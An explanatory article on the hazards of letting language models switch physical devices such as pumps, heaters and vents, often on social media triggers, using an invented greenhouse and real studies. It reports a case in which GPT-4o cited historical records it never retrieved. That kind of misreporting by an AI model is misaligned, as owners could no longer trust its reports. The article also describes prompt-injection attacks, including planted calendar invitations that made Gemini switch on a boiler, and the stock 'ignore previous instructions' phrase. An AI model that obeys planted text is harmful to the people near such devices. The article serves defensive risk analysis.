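# Connecting language models to physical devices and social media triggers: hazards, misuse and safeguards

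## How a language model comes to switch a pump

A language model is a program trained on text to produce text, and it cannot turn anything on or off by itself. To connect one to a physical device, people add ordinary software that takes a command the model has written and switches the device. Builders now run pumps, heaters, lights and robots this way, and some let outside events, such as a social media post, start the process.

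An actuator is a part that changes something physical, such as a pump, valve, heater, motor or lock. The controller is the ordinary software or circuit that switches the actuator when it receives a command. A trigger is the event that makes the model run. After a trigger, the model reads text and outputs a command, and the controller switches the actuator. A sensor then sends the result back to the model as more text. Different people can interfere at different points in this sequence.

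### The example greenhouse

In this invented example, a greenhouse has a 1,000-litre tank, a pump that moves 10 litres a minute, a 2-kilowatt heater and a motorised vent. The beds need about 40 litres a day, which the pump delivers in four minutes. It would empty a full tank in 100 minutes. Software runs a language model every 30 minutes and whenever anyone on a social network mentions the greenhouse's public account.

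Smaller systems of this kind exist. In *Large Language Models for Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to a 50 by 50 by 60 centimetre acrylic box containing a live plant, a 100-watt heater, fans and a watering valve. The model set the heater and the fan.

### One command, link by link

At noon in the invented greenhouse, the timer fires and the software starts the model. This first link carries only the signal to run, and only someone with access to the greenhouse's computer can change the schedule. A common interval is 30 minutes, which is how often a check runs in the standard setup of OpenClaw, a program that runs language models as personal assistants, according to its documentation page *Heartbeat migration*.

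Next, the software assembles the text the model will read. Here it consists of the builder's standing instructions, a description of each device the model can use, and the latest readings: soil moisture 18%, air 24 °C, tank 900 litres. The text can be very short. Rasheed and colleagues requested heater and fan settings with a template of a few sentences. Their software filled in the target temperature (27.34 °C in one run), the current temperature (27.1 °C) and the temperature outside the box (22.6 °C). In that run, the model looked up the records of an earlier experiment and returned settings of about 30% of full power for the heater and off for the fan. The builder writes most of the text, but a faulty sensor, or anyone able to tamper with the sensor, can put a false number into it.

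The model outputs a tool call, a structured command such as "run pump 1 for 60 seconds" that other software carries out. *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model names a tool and gives its arguments (here the pump's number and the seconds), the builder's application performs the operation, and the result goes back to the model as further text. The model then makes another call or finishes. A language model that can make tool calls and act over several steps is an agent. In a single wake-up, the greenhouse's agent might read the moisture sensor, run the pump and read the sensor again. Everyone who contributed to the text the model reads has some influence over which calls it makes.

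A builder can write the tool descriptions by hand or obtain them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents find and call outside tools, including home devices. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and Engadget's *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard* lists Google, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies that support it. Under the MCP specification, a program called a server publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that formally states which arguments the tool accepts. The agent's software fetches this list, which can change over time, and the model picks from it. A tool may also carry notes on its own behaviour, for example that it only reads data, and the specification requires the agent's software to treat these notes as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

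The call now reaches the controller. According to the developer documentation for Home Assistant, an open-source home automation platform, its software checks the arguments against the tool's schema, runs the function behind the tool, and returns either data or an error to the model. The check catches malformed calls, but it catches an unsafe one only if the builder has written a suitable limit into the schema. If the greenhouse's schema accepts any whole number of seconds, a call to run the pump for 6,000 seconds is as valid as a call for 60, and it empties a full tank. The builder can change what happens at this step, and so can an intruder who obtains the controller's password, without using the model.

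The controller closes a switch and the pump runs for a minute, moving 10 litres. This step involves no text, but a blocked hose or a person standing in the greenhouse can still change the outcome. The "done" message the model receives may mean only that the switch closed.

The model depends on the sensors for evidence that water arrived. At half past twelve they might show 890 litres in the tank and damper soil. When students at Carnegie Mellon University built automated growing systems in 2020 that adjusted light, watering and fans, every team had trouble with faulty soil-moisture sensors, and plants went without water they needed. *Mímir* (2026), which describes a language-model agent for irrigating crops over whole growing seasons, points out that each action alters the conditions for the next, so errors compound.

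Now suppose that at 12:50 a stranger writes to the greenhouse's account, "Those tomatoes look thirsty, please give them some water." The mention immediately triggers a run of the model, with the post included in its input alongside the instructions and readings. As at noon, the model makes a tool call, the switch closes and the pump delivers ten litres of water. This time, however, a member of the public has chosen when the model runs and written part of what it reads. The post is untrusted text, meaning anything the model reads that someone other than the authorised user could have written. The timer runs the model only 48 times a day, but there is no limit on the number of mentions. If the model responded to every such request with a minute of water, 100 posts would empty a full tank.

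Commercial products offer the same two kinds of trigger. Anthropic lets customers set a Claude routine to run on a schedule, when an event occurs on the code-sharing site GitHub, or both.

### How a model differs from a fixed rule

Growers can automate watering without a language model, using a rule such as "if the soil is dry, water for one minute". Suppose a simple circuit in the greenhouse applied that rule every 30 minutes. It would have two possible outputs, no water and one minute of water, so the builder could work out the worst case in advance. If the sensor stuck at "dry", the pump would run 48 times a day and deliver 480 litres, twelve times what the beds need, and a full tank would last about two days. This would be bad for the plants, but no social media post could make it worse.

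Giving the public control does not by itself change this. Since 2011 the CheerLights project has allowed anyone to set the colour of a worldwide network of lights by posting a message. Every connected light changes to the latest colour, so a hostile user can do no more than choose a colour that people dislike.

A language model in the same position reads the whole message, and its output depends on the message, the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the readings. The builder can list the calls that the tools permit, which sets an upper limit on what the model can do, but nobody can list in advance which texts will lead to which calls.

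This flexibility is also the reason for using a model. Rasheed and colleagues rewrote the prompt, the text given to the model, to make limiting fan use their controllers' first priority. Fan use fell in all of them, although the versions that consulted a prediction model then held the temperature less accurately when the target was falling. An engineer typically has to repeat the modelling and tuning to give a conventional controller a new objective. Here a sentence was enough, which creates a hazard because other people could also change the controller's behaviour by writing one.

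### Instructions and data

The telephone network once had an older form of this problem. Control signals travelled on the same line as callers' voices, so a whistle at the right pitch could work the switches. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how a new standard in the 1980s moved the control signals to a separate channel, after which whistling had no effect. SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in databases. An attacker types a database command into a form that expects, say, a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from the typed text, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

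Language models have no separate channel for instructions, so the builder's instructions and a stranger's post arrive in the same stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Developers label each part of the text by source and train models to give some labels priority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practice that falls short of "a hard security boundary".

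In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell show how little the labels may count inside a model. They trained classifiers on the internal activity of open models, using passages that were identical except for the label around them, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then took messages that people had typed to chatbots and labelled them as tool output. In the four models tested, the classifiers still rated the text as a user's words, with an average probability between 76 and 88%, so the way the text sounded outweighed its label. These ratings also predicted behaviour. Over 1,000 trials with planted commands, an agent complied 2% of the time in the group where the command was rated least like a user's words, and 70% of the time in the group where it was rated most like them.

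Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text to the model. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives the example of someone telling a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions and reveal its hidden rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in material that the model reads for someone else. David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications, and an applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The applicant can do this without access to the recruiter's system. An attacker targeting the greenhouse would most obviously put such a line in a post that mentions its account.

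Opinions differ on whether this will ever change. David C thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, as SQL injection does, and advises builders to reduce its likelihood and the damage it can do. Ye and colleagues treat it as a failure of perception that better training or design might correct, though they leave open how. Models have become good at resisting the plainest attempts. Of the 2025 OpenAI models that Ye and colleagues tested, all but one followed an ordinary planted command in no more than 2% of trials, and the exception did so in 26%. Even a 2% success rate is a risk if the public can write to the model, because an attacker would need 50 posts on average to succeed, assuming each attempt is independent of the others.

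### Where people already do this

Such connections are ordinary in 2026. *The Agent Goes Autonomous* (2026), a hobbyist's account of a home plant lab, describes a script on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, that starts Claude every 15 minutes to read the sensors and check the actuators. Another developer let Claude run the light, heat mat, fan and pump for a tomato plant. Plantbot's *Giving my houseplants an agent* describes a website that forwards visitors' chat messages to Claude, which can read the sensors on the owner's plants and has a tool for watering them, although the pump has not been added yet. Digital Trends reported in September 2026 that Google Home, a platform for controlling household devices, now allows outside agents. Home Assistant and Homey, two similar platforms, also allow them. Bots on social networks act on posts too, and a thief has exploited this to take cryptocurrency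 from a wallet linked to the chatbot Grok.

### Three sources of harm

Harm in these systems comes from the model's own mistakes, from planted text and from badly chosen permissions.

Rasheed and colleagues recorded a mistake that involved no attacker. They asked the model for settings to hold their box at 31 °C when it was at 28.4 °C, and told the model to use the records of an earlier experiment as a guide. The lookup failed, but the model still returned settings, with the heater at 75% and the fan on, and cited "historical data" it had never retrieved. Both values were within the permitted range, so a schema check would have accepted them.

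Planted text requires a person with a motive, even if it is only curiosity. In the greenhouse, that person could ask for heat on a hot afternoon in a post written to sound like a note from the owner.

Permissions determine how much harm either of these can do. According to David C, a prompt injection can at worst do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, which in the greenhouse are the pump, the heater and the vent. Permissions can also cause harm without either. The builder had allowed anyone with an account on the network to run the pump, so the stranger who asked for water deceived nobody, and the model, which had no instruction to refuse, made no error in supplying it.

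## Ranking the worst that each device could do

A builder can work out how much harm the tools permit before considering how the model behaves. To do this, the builder lists each actuator's worst state, how long that state takes to do harm, whether anyone can reverse the harm, and who suffers it. The list covers harm from the model's mistakes as well as from attacks.

A builder should first draw up the list as if there were no safeguards. The German occupational safety institute IFA (2017), in its guide to machine controls, tells designers to start by assuming that the machine has no protective measures. When they judge whether a person could escape an accident, they may count only physical means of escape, because control components can fail. For the same reason, a builder should not drop a hazard because the model would probably refuse the command. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas,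 2018), a guide to analysing hazards in controlled systems, also keeps an unsafe command on the list when a safeguard exists, because in the worst case the safeguard fails. The builder adds caps and interlocks later, after working out what they have to prevent.

### Hazards in the example greenhouse

Most actuators have more than one bad state. According to Leveson and Thomas, a command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late. A greenhouse pump can therefore do harm by staying off in a heatwave as well as by running.

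Suppose the model in the invented greenhouse has separate calls for "pump on" and "pump off". If it switches the pump on at noon and doesn't switch it off, the pump runs at least until the model's next wake-up at half past twelve. By then it has released 300 litres, more than a week's water for the beds. The table lists this and the other main hazards, with the most serious first.

| Device | Worst state | Time until harm | Reversible? | Who suffers |
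|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vent | Closes on someone's hand | Seconds | Perhaps not | Anyone reaching through it |
| Heater | Runs against something flammable | Unknown, possibly minutes | No | Anyone inside, the owner, neighbours |
| Vent or heater | Vent open, or heater off, in a frost | Minutes to hours | No, if the plants freeze | The owner |
| Pump | Runs dry | Depends on the pump; begins when the tank is empty | Only by repair or replacement | The owner |
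| Pump | Stays on | 300 litres gone in 30 minutes, a full tank in 100 | The tank refills; soaked plants may not recover | The owner, anyone whose floor gets wet |
| Pump | Stays off | About a day or more | Usually, if someone notices early | The owner |
| Heater | Stays on for a day in cool weather | 48 kilowatt-hours used after 24 hours | No, but the cost is small | The owner, who pays for it |

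The electricity in the last row costs about $14 at an assumed price of 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. The same heater can do far more damage on a sunny day with the vent shut. Greenhouse Grower's *Five Things To Consider Before Purchasing A Greenhouse Alarm* cites measurements from a high tunnel, a plastic-covered growing shelter, where the temperature rose by as much as 11 °C in an hour in May. Two commands that are harmless separately can kill the crop when combined, so the builder should also check combinations.

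The frost row depends on the weather and the crop. In the same tunnel, the temperature fell by as much as 8 °C in an hour. At that rate, air at 5 °C would reach freezing in under 40 minutes. A killing frost takes either five to ten minutes with the leaves about 1 to 3 °C below freezing or three to five hours at or just below freezing, according to Vegetable Growers News' *Protect late-season vegetables from freeze damage* (2016). Even a light frost easily damages tomatoes. Closing the vent afterwards does not help plants that have already frozen, because the injury comes from ice forming in the tissue, as the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) explains.

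Many pumps rely on the water passing through them for cooling and lubrication, so running dry can ruin them. The 100 minutes in the table assumes a full tank, so it is the longest warning the owner could get. With 300 litres left, the pump runs dry after half an hour, and with an empty tank it runs dry immediately. A worst-case list should use the shorter times.

### Reversibility and time to harm

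Reversibility comes first in the ranking because noticing a problem later helps only if the harm can be undone. IFA likewise divides injuries into slight ones, which normally heal, and serious ones, including death, which normally do not. It then considers how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the harm. In one of its examples, a guillotine for cutting paper, the moving knife can amputate fingers, the operator reaches under it more than once every 15 minutes, and it drops too fast to dodge. IFA therefore requires the strictest of five reliability levels for the safety controls. The stationary knife causes cuts that generally heal, and the operator can avoid it.

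By these criteria a slow vent is less dangerous than a fast one, because a person has time to pull back. A vent that a model opens in response to strangers' posts is harder to avoid than one that opens at a known time, such as noon, because nobody can predict when the motor will start.

The time a device would take to cause harm determines who or what could still step in. Safety engineers call this interval the process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, defines it as the time between a failure and the hazardous event if the safety function does not act. The safety system has to respond within that time even under worst-case conditions.

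In the greenhouse, the builder can compare the times in the table with the 30 minutes between the model's wake-ups. The model could notice a pump draining a full tank at 30, 60 or 90 minutes, though these checks help little if the sensor is faulty or the model made the original mistake. If the model opens the vent when the air is already near freezing, a hard frost might kill the tomatoes before the next wake-up. An owner who is asleep for eight hours would be too late to prevent either. Where irreversible harm can happen before the model or the owner responds, the device therefore needs protection that works without them. An alert may be enough for a heater that is wasting electricity.

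### Scoring an attack

The hazard table leaves out how easily someone could cause each harm. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, scored harm and ease together. They planted instructions in calendar invitations, emails and other material that Google's Gemini assistants read, and in one case the assistant switched on a boiler in a flat. They rated 14 such outcomes using a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles.

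The researchers rated each attack's financial, operational, safety and privacy impact on a five-level scale from negligible to critical. A financial loss under $100 is minor, for example, and one above $10,000 is critical. The highest of the four ratings becomes the attack's overall impact, so low ratings in other categories cannot offset a serious harm in one. For the boiler, the researchers rated the privacy impact negligible, the financial and operational impacts minor and the safety impact moderate, so the overall impact is moderate.

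The likelihood score is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 (hard for the attacker) to 3 (easy). The attack is rated "very unlikely" below 0.6, "unlikely" from 0.6, "moderately likely" from 1.2, "likely" from 1.8 and "very likely" from 2.4. Nassi and colleagues scored the boiler attack as it stood and again with five safeguards in place.

| Factor | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
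|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3: a laptop or phone | 1: a cluster of specialised processors |
| Expertise | 2: a computing graduate | 1: someone with doctoral-level AI skills |
| Window of opportunity | 3: any time | 3: any time |
| Knowledge | 2: the victim's email address | 0: how the safeguards work inside |
| Preparation time | 3: under a day | 0: several months |
| User interaction | 2: a common request, such as asking for today's meetings | 2: the same |
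| **Average** | **2.5, "very likely"** | **1.17, "unlikely"** |

A matrix then combines likelihood and impact into a risk rating.

| Likelihood | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
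| Unlikely | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

The boiler attack has moderate impact, and safeguards lower its risk from high to low. These safeguards are separating the contexts of the assistant's component agents, checking inputs and outputs against fixed rules, comparing the assistant's behaviour with and without the outside data, asking the user before acting on that data, and preventing one action from triggering a chain of others.

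On the same scale, the invented greenhouse is an easier target than the boiler. A stranger with no skill needs only a phone, the name of a public account and a minute to write a post, and the owner does not have to do anything. All six factors score 3. An attacker could reach the pump in other ways, such as stealing the controller's password, but the easiest route should set the rating. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, note that the vehicle standard gives this approach as an example for cases where several attacks lead to one result.

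### How far the scores hold

The lower scores are estimates, because Nassi and colleagues reasoned about what an attacker would need to get past the five safeguards but did not attack a system that had them. Google deployed defences of its own and reported that they withstood reruns of the original attacks and many variations. In January 2026, Android Authority reported that another security firm had manipulated Gemini through calendar invitations despite these defences, and that Google had since blocked the new method.

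Small changes in the estimates alter the result. The average of 1.17 is just under the 1.2 cut-off, so one extra point on any factor raises it to 1.33 and makes the risk medium. If the attacker needs only the victim's email address and up to a week of preparation, knowledge and preparation time score 2 each instead of 0. The average then becomes 1.83, or "likely", and the boiler returns to high risk even with all five safeguards running.

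Those two scores are likely to rise. Breier and Hou point out that the first attacker may need months to develop a method for attacking car electronics, which others can then copy. They scored one such attack, which disturbs a chip with an electromagnetic pulse, and its feasibility rose from the lowest of four ratings to the highest once a procedure had been published and the copier had unlimited access to a unit. They recommend rating an attack by how feasible it is for the copier, unless there is evidence that each new target requires the work again. Planted text is even easier to copy. If one attacker spent months finding words that passed the safeguards and then posted them online, anyone with a laptop could paste them into an invitation until Google blocked them.

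Breier and Hou also argue that a low feasibility rating is a claim that the target resists attack. Where the potential harm is serious enough, they do not count that resistance until documents or test results support it. Their rule concerns hardware, but the same reasoning applies to the boiler. The cautious choice is to keep its original rating of high until someone has tested the safeguards.

Averaging can overstate how likely an attack is, because an attacker has to meet every requirement at once. An attack that is trivial in five respects but requires secret knowledge of how the assistant works would score 3, 3, 3, 0, 3 and 3. Its average would be 2.5, the same as the boiler attack's, even if nobody outside the company had that knowledge. If an attack can happen at any time and relies on a common request, those two factors contribute five points, so the average cannot fall below 0.83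 and the attack cannot be rated "very unlikely", however difficult it is in other respects.

One of the vehicle standard's example methods, which Breier and Hou describe, adds five unequally weighted factors instead of averaging them. A higher total means a harder attack. Preparation of up to six months adds 17 points, while the need for an expert adds 6. If each factor is set to the closest available level, the boiler attack scores about 38 points with the safeguards in place, far above the 25 needed for the lowest feasibility rating. If the knowledge is easier to get and preparation takes a week, the total falls to 14, which gives the second-highest rating. The rating therefore still depends on those two estimates when the factors are added.

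The adapted method also barely covers time to harm and reversibility, the two criteria that order the greenhouse table. It has no score for time to harm, and under the operational heading it treats reversibility only as how easily the user can undo the action. A user can close a vent with one command, so the operational impact is minor even if the tomatoes have already died. The likelihood factors also require an attacker, so the method cannot score an error such as the heater settings that GPT-4o based on records it had never retrieved. A builder can use the scores to compare attacks, but still needs the hazard table.

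### The 73% figure

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats they analysed pose a high to critical risk. Their own list has four critical risks, two very high, four high, three medium and one low, so 10 of 14, or 71%, are high or above. A conference abstract by Yair, Nassi and Cohen (2025), also titled *Invitation Is All You Need!*, mentions 15 exploits and the same 73%, which would fit 11 out of 15. The researchers do not explain the difference, but they had used both a calendar invitation and an email to stream video of a user, and counting that attack twice would produce those numbers.

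The discrepancy is small, but the percentage is easy to misread. It is a share of the attacks the researchers chose to study, not the chance that a Gemini user will come to harm. The researchers rated phishing "likely" and every other attack "very likely". At either likelihood, an attack with at least moderate impact counts as high risk or worse in the matrix. The percentage therefore mostly reflects their judgments of impact, the part of the score that varies most between installations.

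### The same command in different settings

Leveson and Thomas stress that nobody can tell whether a command is unsafe without knowing its context. Their example is an aircraft's automatic brakes, which are necessary after landing but dangerous during take-off. Likewise, the same tool call that rightly opens the greenhouse vent on a hot afternoon would be a mistake on a freezing night.

The ratings depend on the building as much as the weather. Nassi and colleagues rated switching on a boiler in a flat as moderate, partly because the physical effect is slight and the user can switch it off again. Someone who is away might not notice for hours or days, but they rated the cost of that as minor. They rated opening a window in the same flat as critical. They judged the risk of a burglar climbing in to be severe, but the critical rating came from the risk to privacy, since someone could photograph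 the resident through the window.

In the greenhouse, the command "run pump 1 for 60 seconds" delivers ten litres of water. In a clinic, the same command could send a drug into a patient, and an extra minute might be fatal. Switching the pump off could be just as dangerous, so "off" is not necessarily the safe state. Nobody can take the dose back, and a patient who is asleep or sedated cannot move out of the way. On the scale Nassi and colleagues use, a life-threatening result is critical. If the attack were as easy as the one on the boiler, the risk would also be critical, and the safeguards that reduced the boiler's risk to low would reduce the pump's only to medium.

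A valve in a water plant could cut off a town's water supply or let badly treated water into it. The people at risk did not install the model and may not know that it exists, and some might drink the water before anyone detects the fault. The scale describes harm to a single user, so one patient and a whole town both score critical. Breier and Hou address a similar problem in cars by recording separately whether an attack extends beyond one unit, and they require stronger evidence if it does. For a physical device, the builder can record how far the harm extends by entering the number of people affected in the column for who suffers.

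## Deciding how much control the model gets

Once a builder knows the worst that each device can do, they can decide how much control of it to give the model. There are four broad levels. The model can only report what the sensors show. It can propose an action for a person to carry out. It can choose a target, such as an air temperature of 20 °C, and leave a conventional controller to reach it. Or it can switch the actuator itself.

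| Level | What the model outputs | What works the device | If the model stops responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | "Soil moisture is 18%" | The owner or a timer | The owner hears nothing; the device carries on as before |
| Proposing | "Run the pump for a minute?" | The owner | The owner has to decide alone |
| Setting targets | "Keep the air at 20 °C" | A thermostat | The thermostat keeps to the last target |
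| Direct switching | "Heater on" | The model, through the controller | The heater may stay on |

Each device has its own level of control, so one system can use several levels. The hypothetical greenhouse currently uses direct switching for every device, with the model sending commands to the pump, heater and vent.

Reporting suits devices where mistakes are irreversible, because the model cannot move anything. But a wrong report can still cause harm. If the model reports that dry soil is moist and the owner believes it, the plants go without water.

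If the model can only propose actions, a person has to approve them and may notice that the garden beds are already soaked. But that person has to be available. Watering can usually wait until morning, but a sleeping owner cannot approve heating in time for a hard frost.

The main advantage of having the model set targets is speed. Air in the plastic-covered tunnel described earlier warmed by as much as 11 °C in an hour, so it could gain more than 5 °C between two of the model's half-hourly wake-ups. A thermostat responds within that time and keeps working when the internet connection fails. But it will heat the greenhouse to 45 °C if the model sets that target.

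Direct switching lets the model respond to situations that no rule covers, and it needs little equipment. *The Research Pivot*, a hobbyist's log of a home plant laboratory, describes a plan for Claude to control a radiator through a smart plug costing £20 to £25. Claude would turn the radiator on below 20 °C and off above 24 °C, which an ordinary thermostat can do. The hobbyist also wants Claude to compare how plants grow under different temperature schedules and choose the next one to try. That task does call for a model, but the model only needs to set the target temperatures.

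### Failures that need no attacker

A model can make a reasonable decision based on a false sensor reading. India Education Diary reported that in Carnegie Mellon University's student greenhouses, moisture sensors showed plenty of water in the second growing period although most teams had never watered. The instructors let the students make a one-time adjustment to save the plants. One student suggested a backup rule that limits the number of days without watering.

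The model can also invent a sensor reading, much as GPT-4o cited records it had never retrieved. Ordinary software can catch this error by comparing the model's message with the software's log. If the sensor itself is faulty, the message and the log match, so the owner needs a second sensor or a finger in the soil to find the problem.

**The wrong device.** *SimuHome* (2025), a test of 18 models in simulated homes, lists operating the wrong device as an error type. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) gives the example of a house with robot vacuums on several floors, where finding the right one is harder than switching it on. The greenhouse has only one pump, so this error is unlikely there. If the owner added a second pump for fertiliser, one wrong digit in a call could feed the beds instead of watering them. The log would show a successful call,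 but the level in the water tank would not have changed.

Sometimes the controller carries out a command but its reply gets lost. The greenhouse software receives no reply, so it sends "run pump 1 for 60 seconds" again. If the controller runs both commands, the beds get 20 litres instead of 10, though the log shows one failed call and one success. Repeating "set the heater to 30%" doesn't cause this problem because the command sets a fixed level. For the pump, the builder can number each command and have the controller ignore any number it has already handled.

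The model may also repeat actions that lead to the same error. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez gave one of their agents a second model that looks for this.

A hobbyist who posts as 7101334 built an indoor garden controller that worked for eight to ten hours and then froze. Its outputs stayed as they were, so a heater or humidifier could keep running. No language model was involved, but a model that relies on such a controller would have the same problem. In the greenhouse, separate "pump on" and "pump off" calls are risky because the connection can fail between them. The pump could then drain the tank and run dry while the owner slept. If the command sets a duration of one minute and the controller does the timing, the pump stops by the end of that minute even if the model disconnects. A frozen controller cannot time the pump, so the pump also needs a cut-off that does not depend on the controller.

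The model may change because its supplier withdraws it or because the builder switches to a cheaper one by editing a line of settings. The system may still appear to work, but the new model might start watering at 25% soil moisture where the old one started at 18%, and the owner would first notice a rise in daily water use. Comparing both models on the same saved readings would reveal the difference before the new one controls the pump.

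### How often models make mistakes

*SMH-Bench* (2026), by researchers from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, tested 13 models on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. A model succeeded at a device-control task only if the right devices ended in the right state and unrelated ones had not changed. The researchers ran every model in two set-ups, and the table shows five models' success rates in the set-up that produced the highest overall score.

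| Model | Single commands | Scheduled or triggered actions | Questions about the home | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 64.0% | 88.0% | 85.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 68.7% | 92.0% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 49.3% | 91.0% | 79.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 48.0% | 87.0% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.3% | 21.3% | 76.0% | 56.5% |

The greenhouse model runs 48 times a day, so a 94% success rate would mean almost three errors a day. Even a model that failed once in 1,000 runs would make a mistake about every three weeks.

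These rates do not transfer directly to a greenhouse. Half the tasks were set in homes with far more devices, and some of the test commands were deliberately colloquial or noisy, while the greenhouse's readings arrive in a fixed format. Stronger models have also come out since the test. Many failures would be harmless, since the simulator rejected invalid commands and left the home unchanged.

Models were much worse at setting up actions for later, such as turning on the hallway lights when a sensor detects motion, than at carrying out a single command. A faulty rule also keeps causing errors until someone notices it. A builder who wants the model to set targets should therefore let it enter a number, such as a temperature, but not write its own rules.

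Reporting was not free of errors either. No model in either set-up answered more than 95% of the questions about the home correctly.

A builder who tests only single commands could also overlook the effect of changing models. In the table, replacing Sonnet with Haiku lowers success by about five percentage points on single commands, but by more than 20 on scheduled actions. The surrounding software can matter almost as much. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 65.3% of scheduled actions in one set-up and 49.3% in the other.

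In an older test, HomeBench, the best model succeeded on only 38% of the instructions in the hardest category, according to Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez. That category has instructions for several devices, some of which are invalid. The two tests used different tasks and models, so the gap between 38% and 85% does not measure progress.

### The tomato plant

Simulated homes leave out physical complications such as plant roots and leaking pipes. The best-known trial on real hardware ran from 24 November 2025 to 4 March 2026 in Boise, Idaho, where the developer Martin DeVido put Claude in charge of a tomato plant named Sol. *Sol, the tomato grown by an AI*, a secondary account of the project, lists six devices: a grow light, a heat mat, a circulation fan, an exhaust fan, a water pump and a humidifier. Sensors measured air temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide, soil moisture and the difference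 between air and leaf temperature, and a camera showed the plant. Claude switched every device directly, and DeVido's rule was that no person would water the plant or turn on the light.

Claude woke every 15 to 30 minutes. *Claude is growing a tomato plant*, a blog post written during the run, shows it deciding to give 200 millilitres of water after checking two moisture probes. The plant's daily water use rose from about 1,200 to 2,200 millilitres as the fruit grew, which would take six to eleven waterings of that size a day.

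DeVido streamed the readings and decisions on a public web page and later published a retrospective in *CLAUDE + SOL* under the name d33v33d0. A hundred days of readings would have been more text than the model could take in at once, so DeVido wrote software with a "sleep" tool. At the end of each cycle, Claude used the tool to summarize what it had observed and done, and to choose how long to sleep. The software kept the summary and deleted the rest.

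This design had two risks. A false statement could remain in a summary when the model no longer had the reading that would disprove it. The model also chose how long to wait before its next check, which determined how long a fault could go unnoticed. In the greenhouse, a timer outside the model sets that interval.

The most serious failure came about a month into the run, when a programming error in the microcontroller, the small computer that controlled the devices, shut the whole system down. The secondary account dates the failure to Day 34, while Anthropic's *Claude and Sol the trophy tomato* (2026), the programme entry for a talk by DeVido, mentions a "Day-30 crash". When Claude came back online, every device was off and the plant was wilting. Claude turned on the light, heat mat and fan and gave the plant emergency water, and the leaves recovered.

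HortiDaily reported that the AI detected the problem and quickly restored the equipment. The recovery may have been quick once Claude was running again, but according to the secondary account, the plant was in darkness for 14 hours. With a check due every half hour, Claude missed 28 checks. Anthropic's entry also mentions a "guardian daemon", a background program for recovering from failures, but none of these accounts explains what restarted the microcontroller. It was also fortunate that the devices failed in the "off" position, because a pump stuck on for 14 hours could have flooded the tent.

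The run ended with six to eight ripe tomatoes, each about 5 to 8 centimetres across. It showed that a general-purpose model can keep a plant alive for 100 days and bring it to fruit, which was uncertain beforehand, but one run cannot show how reliable the method is. Even if the method killed 19 plants out of 20, the grower whose plant survived would be the one to attract attention.

One plant also cannot show whether Claude did better than a timer and a thermostat would have. The Carnegie Mellon students grew lettuces and radishes with programs they wrote themselves, although they needed that one rescue.

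DeVido's next project will not settle the question either. According to an announcement reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange OKX, it will compare carbon dioxide levels across four tents with one plant each. An AI runs all four, including the control tent, which has ordinary air. Testing the model itself would require several tents run by Claude and several identical ones under conventional controls.

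### The miniature greenhouse

Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) made this kind of comparison in *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control*, though for temperature control rather than plant growth. They used a plant box like the one in their GPT-4o work described earlier. Each of three kinds of controller had to make the air temperature follow a changing target by setting the heater's power and switching a fan on and off.

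*Model predictive control* uses a mathematical model of how the box warms and cools. At every step it calculates the results of possible settings over the next several steps and picks the sequence with the lowest cost. It applies only the first setting, then measures the temperature and calculates again. The cost of each step was

cost = 10 × (target − temperature)² + *p* × (fan² + heater²)

where the fan is 0 or 1 and the heater runs from 0 to 1. The researchers set *p* to 0 to make accuracy the only goal, and to 1 to discourage use of the devices. With *p* at 1, running the heater at full power costs as much as missing the target by about 0.3 °C.

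*Reinforcement learning* finds a strategy by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Here the program practised for 100,000 steps in a simulation of the box. Extra training on the real box did not improve the program.

The researchers ran the language model, GPT-4o, in 11 versions. Some had only the prompt, some could look up records of earlier runs, and others could try out settings on a prediction model before choosing. They changed the prompt to discourage use of the heater and fan.

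Model predictive control had the smallest average error, and reinforcement learning had a slightly larger one. The language model's results varied widely from version to version. But the temperature sensor was accurate only to within 0.5 °C, which the researchers say makes it difficult to call any controller superior.

The controllers differed more clearly in how they behaved. When device use was not penalized, the reinforcement learning program left the fan on almost all the time, so the heater had to run continuously to compensate. This kept the temperature smooth but used a lot of energy. Model predictive control switched both devices frequently. The best version of the language model followed the target about as well but used the heater and fan more.

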